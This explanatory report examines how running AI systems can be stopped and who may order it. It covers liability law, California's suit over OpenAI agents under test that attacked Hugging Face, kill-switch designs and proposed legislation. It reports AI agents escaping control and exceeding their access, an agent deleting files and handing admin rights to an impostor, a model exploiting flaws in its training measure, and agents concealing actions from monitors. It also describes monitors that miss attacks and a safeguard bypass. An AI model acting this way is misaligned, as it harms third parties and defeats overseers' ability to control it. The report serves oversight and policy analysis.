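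Elish and Hwang recommended changing liability rules to reflect the role of designers and engineers, who know much more about an automated system than the people who use it. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, partly does this. It makes manufacturers pay for harm caused by a defective product, even if they were not negligent. It explicitly counts software as a product, and it treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer.

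Several of the directive's rules make it harder for a manufacturer to shift its liability onto an overseer. A manufacturer's liability to the victim does not shrink when someone else's act or omission also contributed to the harm. If a defect in a self-driving car and an inattentive safety driver together cause a death, the manufacturer owes the family full compensation, though it may be able to recover part of the money from others under national law. The victim's own carelessness can still reduce the sum. The directive's preamble adds that warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, so a developer could not escape liability by writing in the manual that a person must check every output. The developer also cannot exclude its liability to victims by contract.

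Under the directive, liability also depends on who controls the product after it reaches the market. A manufacturer is normally not liable for a defect that arose after that point, unless the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update that remained under the manufacturer's control. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control takes on liability for it.

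People harmed by complex software often cannot show what went wrong, so courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence and must presume a defect if it fails to. Courts must also presume a defect if the product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. The manufacturer can try to rebut either presumption. Once Article 14 of the AI Act applies, an injured person might therefore have a better chance of winning compensation from the developer if a high-risk system has no working stop function.

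These rules apply to products that reach the market or enter service from 9 December 2026. Member states must write them into national law by the same date. If a state misses the deadline, a victim there cannot rely on the directive itself against a private company, but courts must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as possible. Older products remain under the 1985 directive, which did not mention software.

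Whether software is a product is still disputed in the United States. Infobae reports that, to defeat product liability claims in the Tumbler Ridge cases, OpenAI describes ChatGPT as a dynamic online service rather than a tangible product. That argument would have little chance under the new directive, whose preamble counts software used over the internet as a product.

The directive would not help most victims of the welfare agency's system. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage and data loss, but not purely financial losses such as a suspended benefit. It also protects only individuals, so the company with the invoice agent could not use it to recover a mistaken transfer. The directive is aimed mainly at manufacturers. The agency's director, who chose the threshold and the caseload, controls much of the harm but is not a manufacturer,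 and any claim against the agency would depend on other law.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by agents that OpenAI was testing. The lawsuit targets the developer rather than an overseer. In the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state argues that talk of "rogue" AI obscures a simple case in which OpenAI knew that its models were dangerous, removed protections that it builds into its public products, and tested the models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", which would leave no responsibility gap.

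The state alleges that OpenAI violated California's Unfair Competition Law by misleading the public about how safely it tests its models and by letting agents access other organisations' systems without permission. It also alleges a public nuisance, meaning a harm that affects a whole community or a considerable number of people. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the state considers the potential harm to businesses, public institutions and internet users greater than the social value of unsafe testing.

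No individual overseer is a defendant, perhaps partly because nobody was in a position like the Uber driver's. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) notes that the evaluation organisation METR has told Congress that many leading developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (KPBS, 2026) reports that OpenAI admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. That admission seems more damaging than the attack itself, because it concerns a choice people at the company made beforehand.

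California also says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The figure comes from the company's own reports to the state and, as International Business Times UK points out, does not represent 80 confirmed cyberattacks. It is still relevant to whether the harm was foreseeable, although the state would need to show how many of these incidents happened before July and what OpenAI learned from them.

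The state wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and pay up to $2,500 per defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each by the two OpenAI entities named in the suit, the penalties would total at most $400,000. Courts can count violations in other ways, but changing its practices and giving up profits are likely to matter more to the company. Unlike compensation, an order could also prevent another attack.

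OpenAI says that California is singling it out over a problem that every major AI developer has identified. In Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, the company's spokesperson said that since the attack it had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions or goals. He said OpenAI would also keep working constructively with the Attorney General's office.

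The argument that other developers have the same problem is a weak defence if OpenAI could have monitored its agents better, and it could even suggest that the danger was well known. OpenAI's later safeguards do count in its favour when a court considers what further orders are needed. No court has yet ruled on either claim. The two sides also disagree about whether OpenAI has cooperated. The California Attorney General's Office says the company answered its subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knows about. Without those details, an outsider can't tell who at OpenAI saw the warning signs or had the authority to halt the tests.

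## Can a running AI system be stopped, and what does stopping it cost?

Engineers had to define what it means to stop a machine long before anyone wanted to stop an AI system. IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machinery, distinguishes three categories of stop:

- Category 0 cuts the power immediately.
- Category 1 keeps the power on while the machine comes to a controlled halt, then cuts it.
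- Category 2 brings the machine to a controlled halt and leaves the power on.

A second standard, ISO 13850, covers emergency stops. As Perez notes, it requires that a single human action trigger the stop and that the stop override all other functions. Only stop categories 0 and 1 qualify, and releasing the button must not restart the machine.

The better category depends on how the machine reaches a safe state. A robot arm that loses power while holding an engine block might drop it, so a controlled halt is safer. Similarly, if the company instantly ends the invoice agent's program, a transfer may have gone to the bank without appearing in the books, and a clerk might then pay the supplier twice. A controlled stop would let the program finish or cancel that transfer and record where it got to before giving up its logins. But a controlled stop relies on the program working properly, and that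 may be in doubt. Category 2 resembles a pause.

A system halted in a safe state can also become unsafe later. In July 2013, a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil stood parked on a slope above Lac-Mégantic in Quebec. It was held by air brakes that needed a running engine, because its hand brakes were too weak to hold it alone. Perez recounts that firefighters dealing with a fire in the lead locomotive shut down its engine, as railway instructions directed, which cut off the air supply to the brakes. The train rolled into the town and killed 47 people.

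### From escalators to AI agents

Perez compares escalators, process plants, railways and AI agents. The escalator is the simplest case, because anyone can see the hazard and press the stop button. The difficulty is getting people to press it when they should and leave it alone otherwise. Washington's transit authority once avoided publicising its escalator stop buttons because it feared pranks, and ordered prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled him. After the fatal accident near Boston in February 2026, the operator ran a campaign reminding riders to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a second person that July, somebody stopped it within about two minutes.

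Process plants must also be shut down in the right order. A refinery holds material that is hot, under pressure or in the middle of a reaction, and an abrupt halt can cause the leak that operators want to prevent. Engineers therefore plan the order in advance, and often design the plant so that a loss of power or signal moves it towards a safe state. Operators can still misread warnings. At a DuPont plant in Texas in 2014, control-room staff attributed high-pressure alarms to a familiar drainage problem, and a release of toxic gas killed four workers. Attackers can also target the shutdown equipment. In 2017, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware that could reprogram its safety controllers.

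Stopping one train on a railway affects the others, so people in different places have to coordinate. On current trains, a passenger alarm applies the brakes if the train is at a platform. Between stations, it only alerts the driver, who may carry on to the next platform, where people can get out safely. That is sensible, but passengers need to know that someone has received the alarm. At Holland Park station in London in 2013, passengers in a smoky carriage pulled the alarm, saw little or no response, and climbed out onto the track.

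AI agents can combine all these difficulties. Stopping the invoice agent completely may require action by the company, the developer and the bank, because each controls only part of the system. An agent may also shut down at the request of someone who has no authority over it. Perez describes one that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges to a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's. A more capable agent may resist being stopped.

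Even so, in the incidents Perez analysed, somebody stopped the system in 32% of those involving agents, compared with 18% of those involving tools that do not act on their own. But two-thirds of the agent incidents involved threats to physical safety, so the figures are weak evidence about agents that work through software accounts. The classification by autonomy was also the least reliable part of the coding of the incidents.

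### Where an AI system can be halted

In a guide from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026), in *AI Kill Switches*, explain that organisations can stop an AI system at several levels, from the hardware up to the software. At each level, somebody has technical control of the switch, and this need not be the developer or the technology's owner. The stop can also be narrow or blunt. A network operator, for example, can block one address or many. For the invoice agent, the main halting points would be roughly these:

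| Halting point | Who holds the switch | How narrow the stop can be | What else it may halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account or credential | The company, or the bank or e-mail provider that issued the login | One login | Staff and software that share the login |
| Application (the program around the model) | The company or its software supplier | One request or task | Other tasks the program handles |
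| Model service | The developer, or a cloud company that hosts the model | One customer's access | If it closes the whole service, every product that uses the model |
| Network | The company's IT staff, or a cloud or internet provider | One address or connection | Everything else that uses the connection |
| Chip | The data centre's operator | One chip | Other customers' work on that chip |
| Data centre | The operator | One building | Unrelated services in the building |

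When an agent's location is known, it is usually best to try a narrow stop first. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a product from the software company MuleSoft that can halt a single request, a session, an agent or, in an emergency, a whole company account. It then blocks the credentials the agent needs. Blocking credentials works best if the agent has its own identity, as several security specialists recommend in IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*. If an agent that pays invoices shares a bank login with the accounts department, revoking that login also prevents the clerks from paying suppliers by hand.

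A narrow stop can leave an agent able to act in other ways. For example, an agent that has lost its bank login may still be able to e-mail suppliers and promise them money. Gulf News' *AI’s kill switch* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations in August 2026 to prepare for this. According to the centre's guidance, emergency controls may have to restrict an agent's network access and cut its link to the computers running its model, as well as end its processes.

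Switching off hardware is a poor way to stop one agent. Large models run across many machines, so if an operator disconnects one chip, another may handle the agent's next request. Disconnecting all of them would stop the agent, but also everyone else's work. Feldgoise and colleagues accept that a broad stop may still be justified. If a criminal misuses a commercial model, the developer can block that customer's access, but if an agent has escaped without its deployer's knowledge, several organisations may have to coordinate broad stops at the same time.

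### Models that anyone can download

A developer can switch off only the copies of a model that it runs itself. Once it publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine what the model does, anyone who downloads them can run the model without contacting the developer again. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive and takes a little over two hours to download on a fast home connection.

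A developer that has released a model's weights can take down the download page, but it has no access to the computers that hold existing copies, and those copies can be copied again. It could include a stop function in the software it publishes with the weights, but users could remove it. A government could ban the model, but would have to find everyone running it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda published in 2025, raises the possibility that the open release of a sufficiently capable model would make a worldwide off switch infeasible.

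Withdrawing a model can still have some effect. A hosting company can refuse to run a banned model, and a bank can block an agent's account whatever model it uses. The largest models also need expensive specialised chips, which are harder to copy than a file, so some researchers want to build an off switch into the chips.

### An off-switch inside the chip

The most detailed design of this kind comes from Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*. It would build thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, into each AI chip. Each block works as follows:

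1. The block generates a random number and sends it, probably through the chip's owner, to an authoriser such as a regulator.
2. If the authoriser approves, it signs the number with a secret key and returns the result as a licence.
3. The block checks the signature and adds a fixed amount to its usage allowance. Because the random number is new each time, an old licence will not work.
4. Each operation uses up one unit of the allowance. When none is left, the block stops doing some small job that the chip depends on, such as routing data.

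The allowance also starts at zero whenever someone turns the chip on. The chip stops if permission doesn't arrive, so nobody has to send an "off" command, which might never reach a stolen chip in a shielded building. Railways used the same principle in 1898. A driver who heard a warning charge explode on the track and then received no further signal had to treat that as a danger signal.

Petrie estimates that a block needs at most 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would therefore need at most 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in Nvidia's H100 chip. To use a chip without permission, an attacker would have to disable most of its blocks without damaging the circuits around them. The analysis is theoretical, and Petrie recommends including several types of block in case one has an unknown weakness.

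The scheme would have three main practical requirements. First, manufacturers would have to build the blocks into new chips, so the scheme would not affect chips already in use. Second, the signing keys would need protection, because a thief could issue unlimited licences and destroying every copy of the keys would permanently disable the chips. Petrie suggests keeping backups in several places and requiring several independent parties to approve each use of the keys. Third, the chips would need a regular way to request and receive licences.

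This last requirement makes the switch slow. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that a broken network connection does not halt legitimate work. But if a licence covers three days of full use, a chip can run at full speed for up to three days after the authoriser refuses to renew it, and longer if it works more slowly. The blocks also count operations but cannot distinguish what the operations are for, so they cannot stop one agent without also stopping a hospital's work on the same chip. The design suits its stated purpose of preventing unauthorised use of ten thousand chips or more, but it would be of little use against an agent that was emptying a bank account.

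Some proposals are less drastic than an off-switch. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists both off-switches and limits on the connections between chips. These limits might block large tasks that need thousands of connected chips but still allow small ones. Legislators have been wary of mandatory off-switches. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the draft Chip Security Act in the United States would prohibit features that could disable a chip without due process.

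### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Automated systems can do great damage long before a licence would expire. On 1 August 2012, a fault in conventional software caused the US trading firm Knight Capital to lose more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The Securities and Exchange Commission found in its October 2013 order against the firm that a technician had failed to copy new code to one of eight servers. Old code on that server responded to 212 customer orders by sending out a very large number of further orders, which led to about 4 million trades.

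Before the market opened, Knight's system sent staff 97 automatic e-mails that referred to the error, but the firm had not designed them as alerts and staff generally did not read such messages when they arrived. Once trading began, staff tried to repair the system while it was running. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked correctly, and the old code then started sending orders from those servers too.

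The loss averaged about $10 million a minute. If staff had disconnected the servers from the market before looking for the cause, they would probably have saved much of the money. The SEC also faulted Knight for having no procedures for such an emergency, and no adequate control to block orders once the firm exceeded a preset financial limit. An automatic limit suits a fast system better than an overseer with a stop button, because it works without anyone noticing or understanding the problem.

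### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, Hugging Face's security staff, helped by their own AI agents, ended the attack on the company's systems. They could not ask anyone to stop the attacking agents, because neither they nor OpenAI yet knew whose agents were responsible.

According to OpenAI's later account, the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and the company concluded on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. It then moved to contain them. Perez says that tracing the source took four days, but he seems to count from 16 July, when Hugging Face disclosed the attack. Tracing it took a week from the end of the attack.

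Feldgoise and colleagues list questions to answer before ordering an emergency stop: where the incident originates, what is the least disruptive way to end it, who controls that measure and how to contact them, and how to verify that it worked. In this case, finding the origin took much longer than the rest of the emergency, so a faster shutdown mechanism at OpenAI would have made almost no difference. An alert to its staff on the first day might have ended the attack.

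OpenAI has since changed its procedure. According to Axios, an AI system now reads the agents' written reasoning and alerts staff when an agent seems to be doing something dangerous. Staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but a monitor designed after one incident may not catch the next.

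The procedure's best feature is that staff pause the system when they are uncertain. At Knight, staff kept the system running while they looked for the cause. But 30 minutes is a long time for some systems. At its average rate of loss, Knight would have lost about $300 million in that time. OpenAI says it is working towards fully automatic shutdown for severe problems.

Any such procedure also depends on the monitor raising an alarm. Axios reports that Anthropic tested its own monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, running the monitor ten times on each. The monitor caught 8 of the attacks every time and never caught 20. Anthropic designed these attacks for the test, so the results do not measure how often monitoring fails in ordinary use. They suggest, however, that a developer should not rely on a monitor alone to decide when to stop a system.

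### What a stop costs

Stopping a system also stops whatever depends on it. A legal commentary on Mondaq describes a hypothetical accountancy firm whose AI agent registers new clients, checks their backgrounds and sends out contracts. The firm could probably manage without the agent for a few days, but losing it for months could be disastrous. Many customers would also have no claim to compensation. The commentary quotes Anthropic's standard terms, which allow the company to suspend a service that has become unlawful and exclude liability for the customer's losses. When Anthropic withdrew two models in June 2026, British users lost access without warning.

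The director of the welfare agency or the owner of the invoice agent has to weigh this cost against the chance that an alarm is genuine. Let *p* be that chance, *H* the harm that a stop would prevent if the alarm is genuine, and *C* the cost of stopping. Stopping is worthwhile if

*p* × *H* > *C*.

Suppose a malfunctioning invoice agent would cost a company €100,000. If clerks can take over the payments, a day without the agent costs only €2,000, so it makes sense to stop it when the chance of a malfunction exceeds 2%. If nobody can take over, late fees and missed deliveries might raise the cost of stopping to €40,000. The company should then wait until the chance exceeds 40%, by which time much of the harm may have happened. Having a fallback, or stopping only part of the agent's work, therefore makes it reasonable to act on weaker evidence.

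People may hesitate even when stopping is clearly right. Airlines require pilots to break off a landing if the approach is unstable, but Perez cites a finding that pilots do so in only about 3% of such approaches. Most unstable approaches presumably end safely, so pilots learn from experience that they can continue. A manager who has seen several false alarms may likewise learn that she can leave an AI system running. She will also have to explain the cost of an unnecessary stop to her superiors, whereas the harm from a late stop may fall on claimants or suppliers.

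Some critics think a general shutdown is the wrong remedy. In TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*, an executive at the software company ThoughtSpot argues that large organisations run thousands of connected models and services, and that halting them all because of one agent would do more damage than the incident. This is a good argument for giving each agent its own revocable credentials, but a weaker one against keeping a broad stop in reserve. An organisation may not know which agent is responsible, or the harm may be worse than losing its software for a day.

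ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* reports advice to list every process that depends on an AI model, avoid relying on a single provider and have a substitute ready. Small companies are likely to find this hardest. But a fallback that automatically switches to a second developer's model when the first becomes unavailable could also defeat an emergency stop. If the first developer cuts off the invoice agent because it is sending money to the wrong people, the agent might carry on with the second developer's model. The company needs to be able to disable the automatic switch. Clerks who can still do the work by hand are a safer fallback.

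### Drills and timed tests

ITPro cites a survey by the software company Kiteworks in which 79% of 459 security and compliance professionals said their organisation had no tested way to shut down a running AI agent in real time. Kiteworks sells security products, so it has an interest in finding gaps, but the figure was well above the 60% it had forecast.

In November 2026, a report commissioned by California's governor recommended that the state require developers of large AI systems to show they can shut their models down in an emergency, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that developers would need verified protocols for doing so. The state's emergency office would also investigate after every shutdown it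 ordered and update its guidance, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. These recommendations would take effect only if the legislature enacted them.

A demonstration that only times the shutdown command would miss most of the delay. The invoice company could instead have the agent send €1 to an account not on its supplier list, and time each step that follows. Suppose an alert appears after 6 minutes, a manager takes 15 minutes to decide, and the IT department takes 2 minutes to revoke the logins. If the agent sends one transfer a minute, it makes 23 more before it stops. Revoking logins faster would prevent at most 2 of those, but letting the clerk who sees the alert pause the agent without waiting for the manager could prevent up to 15. The company should also time how long it takes to confirm that nothing is still running, and to restart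 without paying anyone twice.

Companies can run such a test on a copy of the system, but that will not show who depends on the real one. To find out, they would have to turn off the live agent for a morning, with clerks standing by, and see which suppliers, staff and programs have trouble. If managers consider that too disruptive, they are unlikely to shut the agent down when an alarm goes off.

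## Who may order a shutdown, and on what evidence?

A company can measure how quickly it shuts down its own agent, but such a drill assumes that somebody at the company wants to stop it. If the company has not noticed a problem, or denies that there is one, somebody else may need the right to order a stop. Perez argues that designing a better switch will not settle who that should be. He thinks any law on stopping a machine has to answer four questions:

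- What is it technically possible to stop, at which point, and with what side effects?
- Who may stop it, and over whose objection?
- What evidence is enough to justify a stop?
- Whose knowledge counts in deciding whether that evidence exists?

These questions are harder to answer for the welfare agency's fraud system than for an escalator. The director may switch the system off, but it is unclear how many wrong flags would justify doing so. Honest claimants whose payments have stopped are the first to know that a flag is wrong, but their complaints may never reach her as evidence about the system.

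Many of the laws Perez surveyed leave an organisation to judge the danger of its own system, as the EU's AI Act does with the deployer's duty to suspend. He identifies only two risk-based triggers that the organisation does not judge for itself: South Korea's emergency shutdown, and a transitional rule in Vietnam that lets the state halt older systems if it finds they may cause serious harm.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to officials, within 24 hours if someone is at imminent risk of death or serious injury. But neither law gives those officials the power to halt the model or specifies what they should do with a report.

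### What stopped harmful systems in the past?

The incident study by Perez also shows who stops AI systems in practice. He took its 1,400 incidents from the May 2026 edition of the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near-harms, after setting aside 80 others to develop his method. The two language models that coded them, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, did not see each other's answers. Perez settled their disagreements by rules he had fixed beforehand, and decided the disputed cases about agents and physical harm himself. He dropped 187 incidents in which AI was only incidental to the harm. In his revised results of October 2026, the remaining 1,213 divide as follows:

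| What stopped the system | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 972 | 80.1% |
| A private decision, such as a developer withdrawing its product | 76 | 6.3% |
| An order from an agency or the executive | 58 | 4.8% |
| A court order | 41 | 3.4% |
| A platform or cloud provider cutting it off | 34 | 2.8% |
| A technical cutoff inside the system | 32 | 2.6% |

The built-in cutoff, which most people imagine when they hear "emergency stop", was the least common of the five mechanisms. Institutions carried out most of the stops. In 2016 Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day, after it began producing racist messages, and in 2019 the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on preliminary evidence from two fatal crashes.

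Perez also asked whether anyone could have stopped the other 972 systems. In 340 incidents, somebody had a way to stop the system and did not use it. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but the authority for it did not exist in 506 incidents and the technology did not exist in 126. He found no incident in which a stop would have been impossible in principle.

This split varies greatly by type of harm. Authority was the missing element in 92% of the cases of economic harm, 90% of societal harm and 83% of informational harm, but in only 20% of those involving physical harm and 14% of those involving AI agents. Perez's example of missing authority is COMPAS, software used in American courts. Critics had documented its errors for years and any court system could have stopped using it, but no institution had the job of reviewing it and suspending it if necessary.

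The figure of 80% probably understates how often people stop AI systems, because the database collects things that went wrong. If an engineer notices a fault and halts a system before it hurts anyone, that is less likely to make the news. It can also be hard to decide what counts as a stop. Perez's rules exclude withdrawals after the harm is complete, so he doesn't count a shopping mall taking its security robots out of service within days of one hitting a child. But he counts Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests after the death in Tempe, which seems much the same.

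The finding about missing authority is weaker still. The two models agreed in about 80% of incidents on what had stopped the system, but in only about 60% on whether a stop had been feasible. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.46 and 0.32 respectively, though this measure tends to give low scores when most cases fall into one category, as they do here. Perez re-examined 24 mostly difficult cases on which the models had agreed, and changed the coding of 5. He has no figure for how well the models agreed on whether authority or technology was missing.

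The result also depends on how he classified deepfakes and other harmful content. His rules treat these as cases of missing legal authority, though he accepts that nobody can reliably screen such content in advance. If every informational harm counted as a technical problem instead, authority would be the missing element in 43% of the 632 cases rather than 80%. The result for agents rests on only 35 cases. Technology was missing in 30 of those, and 23 of the 30 involved vehicles or robots. Only six involved software agents like the one that pays invoices, so the study provides little evidence about them.

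### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

In June 2026, the US government had Anthropic's most advanced models taken out of use within hours. Anthropic had released one model in two versions on 9 June. The public version, Claude Fable 5, had safeguards that blocked requests related to cyberattacks and some other subjects. The other version, Claude Mythos 5, had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work. The government then learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws.

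On the afternoon of 12 June, Anthropic received a letter directing it to suspend access to both versions for every foreign national, including its foreign employees. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the letter came from the Commerce Department. Perez cites an Axios report that the company had 90 minutes to take Fable 5 down. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both versions from everyone.

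Anthropic obeyed but disagreed. In Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company made four main objections:

- The letter gave no details of the security concern, and officials had offered only verbal evidence of one narrow technique.
- The flaws in the demonstration it had seen were minor and already known, and other public models could find them without any bypass.
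- Nobody had told Anthropic of a bypass that had led to harm.
- Probably no developer can prevent every bypass, so the same standard would halt nearly all new releases.

The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a law that made the process transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how access returned in stages. On 26 June, the government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the export controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available worldwide on 1 July. Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained an additional filter. It blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocks more harmless programming requests than before.

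If Anthropic's account is right, the shutdown achieved little, because attackers could have got the same help from other models. Anthropic says that several less capable models found the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the one attack in the report. But Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion. The government has not published the directive or its evidence, and officials may have known something that Anthropic did not. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the order was justified.

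Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's broader argument that the United States has enormous power over advanced AI but no coherent legal standard for using it. An executive order signed on 2 June set up voluntary early access to new models and expressly declined to authorise mandatory licensing. Four weeks later, the commerce secretary said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. In effect, export law had let the government license one model, although no statute set out the conditions for a licence.

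### When developers stop themselves

OpenAI made its own decisions to pause training during 2026, without a government order. In a related case in August, described by Perez, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, a model it was developing, had reached the company's highest threshold for cyberattack capability. It paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. Other development continued. OpenAI's decision to delay the release of GPT-5.6 in June was less voluntary, since the government had asked for the delay and the company complied under protest, but no law required it to agree.

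Anthropic has also stopped some of its own work. In February 2026 it undid part of a model's training after finding that the model was exploiting flaws in how the training measured success, and in April it froze some of its training environments. It did not disclose either step until August.

A developer can act within hours on evidence nobody else has, and does not need to convince a court. But each pause costs it money and lets competitors gain ground. Outsiders cannot hold the developer to account for stopping too rarely if they learn of a pause only months later and never learn of the times managers considered one and carried on.

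### Proposals for a government power

Frazier (2026) complains in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that lawmakers have not made clear who would order a shutdown, what it would switch off, or when it would be justified. The most detailed answer in Congress is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (US House of Representatives, 2026), a bill that Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced in July. It would apply to AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, if the company offers them to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous calendar year.

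These companies would have to be able to do four things: stop a system from producing outputs, end users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these measures after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. There are four kinds of covered incident:

- Someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
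- The system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage.
- The system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system escapes control, for example by pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, or by gaining access to its own weights without permission.

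Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* stresses that the government would have no direct access to a developer's servers. The company would carry out the order, preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied, which officials would then have to verify. Perez regards the bill as the first American proposal to give a public authority power over a system in operation, but notes that it does not cover computing hardware or specify the sequence in which to apply its measures.

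Other proposals, and one existing law, divide the decision differently:

| Measure | Who decides | Trigger | Review and penalties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (US House) | Secretary of Homeland Security | A covered incident has occurred | Reconsideration, then a federal appeals court; up to $20 million a day for defying an order | In committee in late November 2026 |
| AI Emergency Button Act (US Senate) | The developer | The developer's own judgement | No government order to review | An objection blocked fast passage on 16 September 2026 |
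| California's recommendations | The state's emergency office | An imminent threat | An investigation after every shutdown | Need legislation |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | European Commission | Whenever it considers a measure necessary and appropriate | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | In force |

Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require developers of advanced models to build an emergency stop but let them decide when to use it. It would avoid giving the government a new power, but would do nothing about a developer that refuses to stop. *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (News, 2026) reports that Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent and that Senator Rand Paul objected. The Senate never voted on the bill's merits.

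The EU's power is the only one in the table that already exists. The Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, the kind that many different products rely on. Perez classes this as a power over what is on the market rather than over a system in operation. It seems better suited to dealing with a lasting defect in a model than to stopping an agent during an attack. National authorities can also act against systems that break the Act's rules, but they may give the operator up to 15 working days to respond. According to Perez, Britain had no binding AI statute as of July 2026.

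Congress could also affect what California does. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes a rival House bill that, as introduced, would bar states from adding new duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. The rival bill might leave a state free to order shutdowns but make it harder to get the evidence it would need. One of the bill's sponsors has since suggested letting states keep stricter rules. Lieu wants his own bill passed before the current Congress ends in January.

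### Would the House bill have helped Hugging Face?

In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), the sponsors claim that their bill addresses the problems behind both the attack on Hugging Face and the order against Anthropic. The text gives reasons to doubt this.

The bill might not cover the model that OpenAI was testing. Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill covers systems offered to third parties, and OpenAI had reportedly not released this one. The revenue test creates a wider problem if it applies to each model separately, because a model released in 2026 would have no revenue from 2025 and would fall outside the bill for the rest of the year, however dangerous it was. On that reading, Fable 5 would have been exempt in June. The Secretary would have to update the definitions every year and could presumably close this gap, but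 the bill would be clearer if it counted the company's revenue from all its models.

The bill's exemption for testing might also cover the attack, since an incident counts only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail, and the bill defines it as taking place in a controlled environment. A government lawyer could argue that the environment stopped being controlled once the agents reached the internet. OpenAI's lawyer could reply that the agents were still taking part in an internal evaluation, which is "other structured testing", a phrase the bill doesn't define. The government's argument seems better, because the exemption presumably exists to let developers provoke dangerous behaviour safely, and nobody at Hugging Face had agreed to take part. Congress could remove the doubt by ending the exemption whenever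 a system acts on computers outside the test.

Even if the bill had clearly applied, an order would have come too late. The Secretary would not have known which company to address until 20 July, a week after the attack ended. Developers would also have 15 days after becoming aware of an incident to report it, so OpenAI could have waited until 4 August. The government could still have inspected the company's records afterwards and required it to keep its tests suspended.

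California's trigger, an imminent threat, is broader. If a developer's tests showed that a model already in public use could help attack a power grid, and officials learned that a criminal group was preparing to use it, California could act at once. The Secretary would probably have to wait for the attack, because tests don't count and the other conditions require something to have happened. The wait need not last until somebody is hurt, though, because concealing an action from a monitor is already a covered incident. A supporter quoted in the sponsors' release says the bill lets the government act on a "credible risk" of catastrophe, but that phrase appears in a passage on what capabilities the Secretary should consider requiring, not in the power to issue orders.

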